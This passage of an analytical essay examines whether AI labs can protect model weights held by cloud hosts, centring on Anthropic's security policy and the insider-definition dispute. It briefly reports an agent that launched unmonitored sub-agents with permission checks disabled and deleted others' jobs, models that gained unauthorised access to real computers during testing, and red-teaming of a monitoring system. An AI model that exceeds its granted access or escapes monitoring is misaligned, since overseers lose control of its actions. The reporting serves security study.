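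A lab can also decide which models each host receives. Anthropic already offers only some of its models on Azure's machines. It could limit its most dangerous weights to one or two well-defended hosts and sell older models through many clouds. This would let it keep its bargaining power and most of its customers. The restriction would have to apply to the weights themselves, since keeping Mythos 5 off a host achieves little if that host runs Fable 5.

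## What labs claim for their own security, and the dispute over Anthropic's commitment

When a lab stores its model weights on another company's machines, outsiders mostly have to rely on the lab's own account of how well it protects those weights. Anthropic publishes an unusually detailed account, which lists the kinds of attackers it doesn't expect to stop. In November 2025, a critic argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own security policy because people at its cloud hosts could steal the weights.

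### Which thieves Anthropic aims to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023, ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models could be. Anthropic calls the stronger set of safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how Anthropic first applied them that May, when it released Claude Opus 4.

One part of ASL-3 makes the models harder to misuse, and the other aims to keep their weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. The table compares Anthropic's list of attackers with RAND's security levels.

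| Possible thief | Does ASL-3 cover them? | RAND level that should stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal gangs and terrorist groups | Yes | SL1 to SL3 |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | SL3 |
| State hackers using broad, untargeted methods | Yes | No separate level |
| Insiders with no access to systems that process weights | Yes | SL3 |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No | SL3 |
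| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | SL4 or SL5 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No | SL4 |
| A host's technicians and executives | Disputed | SL3, if they count as insiders |

A lab could fully meet ASL-3 without reaching RAND's SL3, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders with real access and ASL-3 does not cover them.

Anthropic widened the exemption for insiders in the month it released Opus 4. According to Anthropic (2026), the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective from 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them, a change Anthropic called a minor revision.

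The change looks larger given Anthropic's definition of "sophisticated," which is based on access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a non-binding plan to replace persistent, high-privilege access with temporary access that employees would have to request, giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Under that plan, everyone who legitimately works with the weights can request access and so falls within the exemption, which leaves ASL-3 covering only the insiders with the least opportunity to steal anything.

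Anthropic still can't ignore authorised accounts, though, because ASL-3 is supposed to stop criminals, and a criminal who takes over an engineer's account has the same access as the engineer. A control that catches the criminal may also catch a dishonest engineer, even though Anthropic no longer promises to stop dishonest engineers.

### Ten controls, sorted by who operates them

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic divides attacks on model weights into six categories, including physical attacks and attacks on cloud infrastructure, and lists ten notable controls. Anthropic does not separate the lab's role in these controls from the cloud host's, but it describes them clearly enough to attempt the division.

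| Who makes the control work | Controls |
|---|---|
| The lab (4) | A second employee approves each request for weights; staff devices run only approved software; staff log in with hardware keys; only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights |
| The lab sets the rule, but the host's systems help to enforce it (6) | Limits on outgoing data; a ban on storing weights outside approved locations; hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts; separation of networks; central monitoring of logs; rejection of sensitive commands from unapproved networks |
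| The host alone (0) | None listed |

The four controls in the first row would work equally well with any host, but those in the second are only as good as the host's own systems. For example, an hourly login does little good if a thief can forge it, as Storm-0558 did at Microsoft.

None of the ten items on the list directly restricts what a technician standing at a server can do, although physical attacks are one of Anthropic's six categories. Hyperscalers have guards and door controls, and Anthropic may require more in its contracts or have withheld the details. But outsiders can't tell from the list what Anthropic requires of a host before sending it weights.

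Anthropic's own controls have gaps too. According to rud.is's summary of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic wasn't monitoring any of them and found out only because one deleted a large number of other jobs.

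The agent stole nothing, and Anthropic believes it deleted those jobs by mistake. But an agent running with an employee's access is in much the same position as an insider, and this one was discovered only through the damage it did. Anthropic has since added blocks that would very likely have prevented the episode, though its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses such clusters. Anthropic had also let an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking its monitoring system. The employee found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

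### What changed in the August 2026 report

The August report left the scope of ASL-3 much as it was. According to rud.is, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using new zero-day attacks. In February, it had said only that stopping them would take more investment in security than it had made so far.

Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' defences, so its statement about them is an informed opinion. Its admission about itself is stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to understate its own security. The statement also covers Google, which develops frontier models in its own data centres. If Anthropic is right about Google, even a lab with a hyperscaler's security staff, buildings and chips can't stop a determined state.

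Besides the new capacity at less mature providers, Anthropic gave two other reasons to expect that weights would become harder to protect. First, models were improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. Second, as labs check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A lab that closes off its public interface may therefore lead more attackers to target its hosts.

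The public version of the report again lists ten controls, but Anthropic removed its caveats on six of them without saying which. Withholding known weaknesses from attackers is sensible, though it means readers may rely on a control that Anthropic considers weak.

Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has no current plans to release the model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) objected that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions, although he thought a theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad. ASL-3 is a minimum, so Anthropic may guard this model more closely. It has a good opportunity to do so because a model with no outside customers needs far fewer copies.

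The report also showed a difficulty in matching security to capability. Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests of the model's abilities no longer registered improvements. A lab that raises its security when a model reaches some threshold needs tests that can detect when this happens, or the model may pass the threshold without the stronger protection.

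### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have made broadly similar promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares their policies and finds that each developer commits to protecting weights from more sophisticated thieves as its models become more dangerous. The policies also set conditions for halting development or deployment if the protections are inadequate.

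OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches High needs matching security controls before release. The framework describes kinds of control, such as layered defences and audits, but has no list of attackers comparable to Anthropic's. Outsiders would therefore find it harder to argue that a particular theft, including one by a host's employees, had put OpenAI in breach.

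OpenAI said that if a model reached Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards to match. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers directly to RAND's security levels. The 2025 versions recommended security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. Google DeepMind presented these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, partly because one developer's security does little good if thieves can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

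Google DeepMind belongs to a hyperscaler, so it can run its models without letting another company's staff near the machines. A senior Google executive has no need to steal Gemini's weights, because Google already owns them. But Ding was a Google employee, and he still copied AI secrets. Google DeepMind recommended only SL2 for models that could help someone build a weapon. Google could presumably afford more security, so the recommendation seems to reflect how much Google DeepMind thought the danger justified.

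### The argument that Anthropic was in breach

The dispute over Anthropic's policy began with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. In Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), he argued in five steps:

1. A lab's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them.
2. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and it did not exempt those at its hosts.
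3. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
4. A senior executive at one of these companies could get a team to the right machines, for example by having someone alter the entry logs.
5. A competent team with unlimited physical access could copy the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. He objected that the company's actions didn't match its written promise, and he wanted such promises to mean something. He did not think its choice of hosts was especially reckless.

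The first step of the argument holds wherever the weights are readable on a host's machine. Confidential computing could make that step false, but Anthropic said in June 2025 that it still relied on its hosts for physical security and the hypervisor. Habryka cited the white paper on confidential inference as a sign that ordinary data centres lacked the protections the paper recommended.

The third step is weaker than it looks because Habryka inferred where the weights were from lists of regions where customers could use Claude, and those regions don't always hold the weights. Still, his argument requires only one data centre with a readable copy, and Amazon runs the models itself on Bedrock.

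Habryka was most worried about Microsoft, which had just announced that it would offer Claude. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had already raised concerns about this. Habryka thought Microsoft's data centres were substantially less secure than Amazon's or Google's, so even attackers without a state's resources might now get the weights. He put this in a postscript because he was much less sure of it.

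Microsoft's machines may not have held any model weights at that point, since Anthropic was apparently running the service on its own infrastructure. The worry is more relevant now that customers can choose to run Claude on Azure. Microsoft's record on identity security gives the worry some support, though it is not direct evidence about the security of the buildings.

The last two steps are plausible, but nobody has shown that they would work. The cheap attack on encrypted memory described earlier suggests that a technician could defeat at least some hardware protections. Copying terabytes of data from a group of accelerators without interrupting the service would be harder, and several people would have to take part and keep quiet. A host that operates the model might not need a physical attack, because an executive could ask the engineers who maintain the underlying software to copy the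 data.

### Anthropic's two defences

Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant none of the hosts could take the weights even if a senior executive wanted to. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 change on insiders addressed the concern.

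Clinton's first answer establishes less than it seems to. If ASL-3 does not cover certain people, applying it in every data centre will not cover them either. The answer does rule out the embarrassing possibility that Anthropic was knowingly holding its hosts to an easier standard.

A lab can also be wrong about how a partner has set up its systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their hacking safeguards for a test, gained unauthorised access to real computers. The models reached the internet because another company's testing environment was misconfigured. According to thezvi, Anthropic noticed only when the trouble at OpenAI that summer prompted it to review old tests. These incidents are a reason to want more than a lab's assurance that its partners meet the standard, although they did not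 involve stealing weights.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope because of the May 2025 change, and that this was a separate point from Clinton's. He also doubted the scenario itself, because he didn't think the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable.

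Karnofsky thought the main danger from models at that level was their use by an individual or a small terrorist group. To prevent that, a lab needs security that keeps out most opportunists, and a theft by Amazon or Google would add little risk. This is a reasonable account of what ASL-3 was for, but it isn't enough by itself to settle what Anthropic had promised, because the company had included corporate espionage teams in its own list of attackers to defend against.

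### Who counts as an insider

Karnofsky's defence depends on counting people at a company that hosts the weights as insiders. Habryka thought this definition was too broad. He argued that if receiving the weights made a rival's chief executive an insider, Anthropic could send them to any rival that promised not to use them and still comply with its policy.

Karnofsky cited a definition of "insider" from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that is based on authorised access rather than employment. Companies often count contractors as insiders, so his usage was not unusual. A participant in the discussion searched RAND's report and found that it gives employees as an example of insiders, which leaves room for others, although it almost always mentions only employees.

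Habryka replied that 5 to 15 people he had consulted, many with some cybersecurity background, shared his reading, and that the AI models Claude and Gemini had produced the same one. The people's agreement is better evidence than the models' output, but he chose whom to ask. He estimated a roughly 75 percent chance that a neutral third party would agree with him. Karnofsky remained unconvinced that his own reading was the unusual one.

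The two men then found that they disagreed about a more basic question than employment, namely what kind of access makes someone a sophisticated insider. Anthropic's definition refers to access to "systems that process model weights", but Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves. The choice of wording changes what Anthropic has to defend against, and Karnofsky said that even after asking colleagues he didn't know why the policy used the wording it did.

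| Who is a sophisticated insider | What happens to most of a host's technicians and executives | Consequence for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can get access to systems that process weights | They are exempt | It complies even if they could take the weights, but the exempt group may be very large |
| Anyone authorised to access the weights themselves | They are covered | The exempt group is smaller, but it has to stop a theft by all the others |

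The policy's wording fits the first definition, but Karnofsky's explanation fits the second. He can't argue both that the exemption is narrow, because the group in the second definition is small, and that Habryka's scenario is out of scope, because the group in the first is large.

After Karnofsky clarified his view, Habryka returned to his original charge. He argued that, on Karnofsky's view, Anthropic had promised to stop most people in a host's data centres, because they have no permission to access the weights. Karnofsky replied that his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought such protection unlikely. They did not resolve this factual disagreement, and no public evidence could settle it.

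The definition also explains why their estimates of the number of insiders were so far apart. Habryka was counting people who can reach the machines and Karnofsky was counting people with permission, so both could be right. Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people had the kind of access the policy describes, whereas he and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access, and thought that most insiders worked at Anthropic.

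### Would a cloud executive order a theft?

Habryka's personal guess was that there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 percent chance that one of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He expected the resulting scandal to be about as large as Volkswagen's emissions-cheating scandal, which was enormous but shows that big companies sometimes take such risks.

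If the three companies were equally likely to try, and decided independently, 6 percent would come to about 2 percent each. The invented figure used earlier for the total risk at one hyperscaler, including criminals, spies and accidents, was also 2 percent. An attempt can fail, so the chance of a successful theft would be lower. But if Habryka's guess is right, the host's own leaders are a substantial part of the risk, whereas Karnofsky considered them close to irrelevant.

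There are good reasons to think 6 percent is too high. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell it a great deal of computing. If either were caught stealing a model, it would risk that business and the trust of all its other cloud customers. It would also find it hard to use the stolen model openly.

However, all three companies develop their own AI models, and a leading rival's weights become more valuable as AI improves. Karnofsky's doubts applied only until models became far more capable. No published account describes such an attempt in the year since Habryka wrote, but someone who put the chance at 6 percent would also have expected to see none.

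For theft by states, access to the machines matters more than the executive's involvement. A foreign intelligence service might be able to reach the same machines with fewer people by recruiting a data-centre manager. Anthropic openly says that ASL-3 does not cover insiders working for a state, so that point is not in dispute.

A participant in the discussion questioned whether good security was desirable. A lab that expects its rivals to steal a model has less reason to spend $100 billion training it, so poor security might slow a race between labs. Governments could also examine stolen copies for dangers the lab had hidden, though the participant admitted this would be a terrible substitute for proper inspections. The argument also ignores what else thieves might do with the model, since nothing would limit stolen copies to well-meaning governments.

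### The policy after the dispute

Habryka suggested that Anthropic fix the policy by exempting major cloud companies by name, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it clearly. Karnofsky promised to argue for a clarification in the next version. He also said the existing policy had probably been too specific, because nobody could know in advance which measures would make the most sense.

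Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 was built around a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports. Earlier versions had tied ASL-3 to lists of required controls, which Anthropic now called "overly rigid". The new version kept the ASL-3 label and the general aim.

The rewrite did not settle the argument about insiders, and Habryka could repeat most of his argument using the new text. The February Risk Report still covers corporate espionage and exempts anyone with access to "systems that process model weights". Its definition does not specify whose employees are included.

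The strength of the promise did change. In its roadmap, Anthropic commits to protections at least as rigorous as today's and hopes they will keep stopping most attackers, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This wording is more realistic, since nobody can guarantee results against opponents who keep improving, but it also makes the policy harder to violate. If a host's employee stole the weights tomorrow, Anthropic could more easily describe the theft as a missed goal than under the old policy.

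Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter than its own practice. According to thezvi's summary of the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by August 2026, Anthropic recommends that weight theft should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. ASL-3 does not cover such insiders. A company may reasonably refuse to take on a burden alone that it would accept if its rivals did too, so the gap isn't necessarily hypocritical. But it suggests that Anthropic regards ASL-3 as too weak for the long run.

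An outside reviewer could examine questions that Anthropic can't discuss in public, such as what its hosts' technicians can do. Since April 2026, the policy has authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, to request external reviews of the Risk Reports. According to thezvi, the trust had not requested one for the August report.

### The roadmap and isolated networks

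Stopping states would require the kind of isolation that RAND describes for SL5, and Anthropic has been testing how practical that is. It planned to finish the first phase by 15 May 2026. Ten days before the deadline, it postponed the date to 30 September so that the same people could work on more ordinary security improvements first. In the same update, Anthropic expressed the doubts mentioned earlier about isolated networks during the period when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

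The company was probably right to put ordinary improvements first, because its biggest weaknesses were ordinary. For example, an isolated research network would not have prevented Cathedral's break-in that October. But the delay left less time to prepare for state hackers.

In its October report, Anthropic said it had broadly achieved the first phase. It had built the prototypes described earlier, examined the systems that would take longest to change, listed the controls that an isolated network would need, and begun introducing them into its working systems. Its plan to run models in isolated environments soon is the most concrete step towards stopping state attackers, although the roadmap doesn't give their location. If the environments are in a rented data centre, the host's technicians will still be near the machines.

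A second project is meant to verify that each answer came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built a prototype that works on its live service, and began digitally signing all the text that models send through its internal systems. The signatures have exposed one rare and harmless error. The project is meant to detect tampering, but it might also help against theft. Rejecting anything the model would not have written would make it harder for a thief to smuggle weights out in small pieces disguised as ordinary answers.

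Anthropic also wants complete records of its important AI development work by 1 January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by employees and by its own models. This could fill gaps like the one that hid the unmonitored agents. But the goal covers Anthropic's internal environment, so the searches would catch a host's technician only if the host supplied the necessary records.

Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and it aims to finish the broad set of security improvements in the middle of that year. If both dates hold, its models could become much more valuable to a foreign state several months before those improvements are finished.

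### Outside estimates of labs' security

Few outsiders have rated labs on RAND's scale. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay online by June 2026, describes frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3, enough to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states. These are rough judgements by different people, and either could easily be wrong by a level, so they are only weak evidence of steady progress over about a year.

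The newer estimate may be generous, at least for Anthropic, because ASL-3 doesn't cover insiders whom SL3 should stop. The break-ins by Hacktron and Cathedral suggest that a gang trying to reach labs' weights could get through the first stages fairly cheaply, though they don't show that the weights' security is below SL3.

A single security level for the whole industry also doesn't show differences between hosts. If Habryka's first step is right, a lab that has reached SL3 in its own offices but keeps a readable copy of its weights with an SL2 host has only SL2 protection for that model. Neither estimate gives separate levels for hosts, so neither can show how often this happens.
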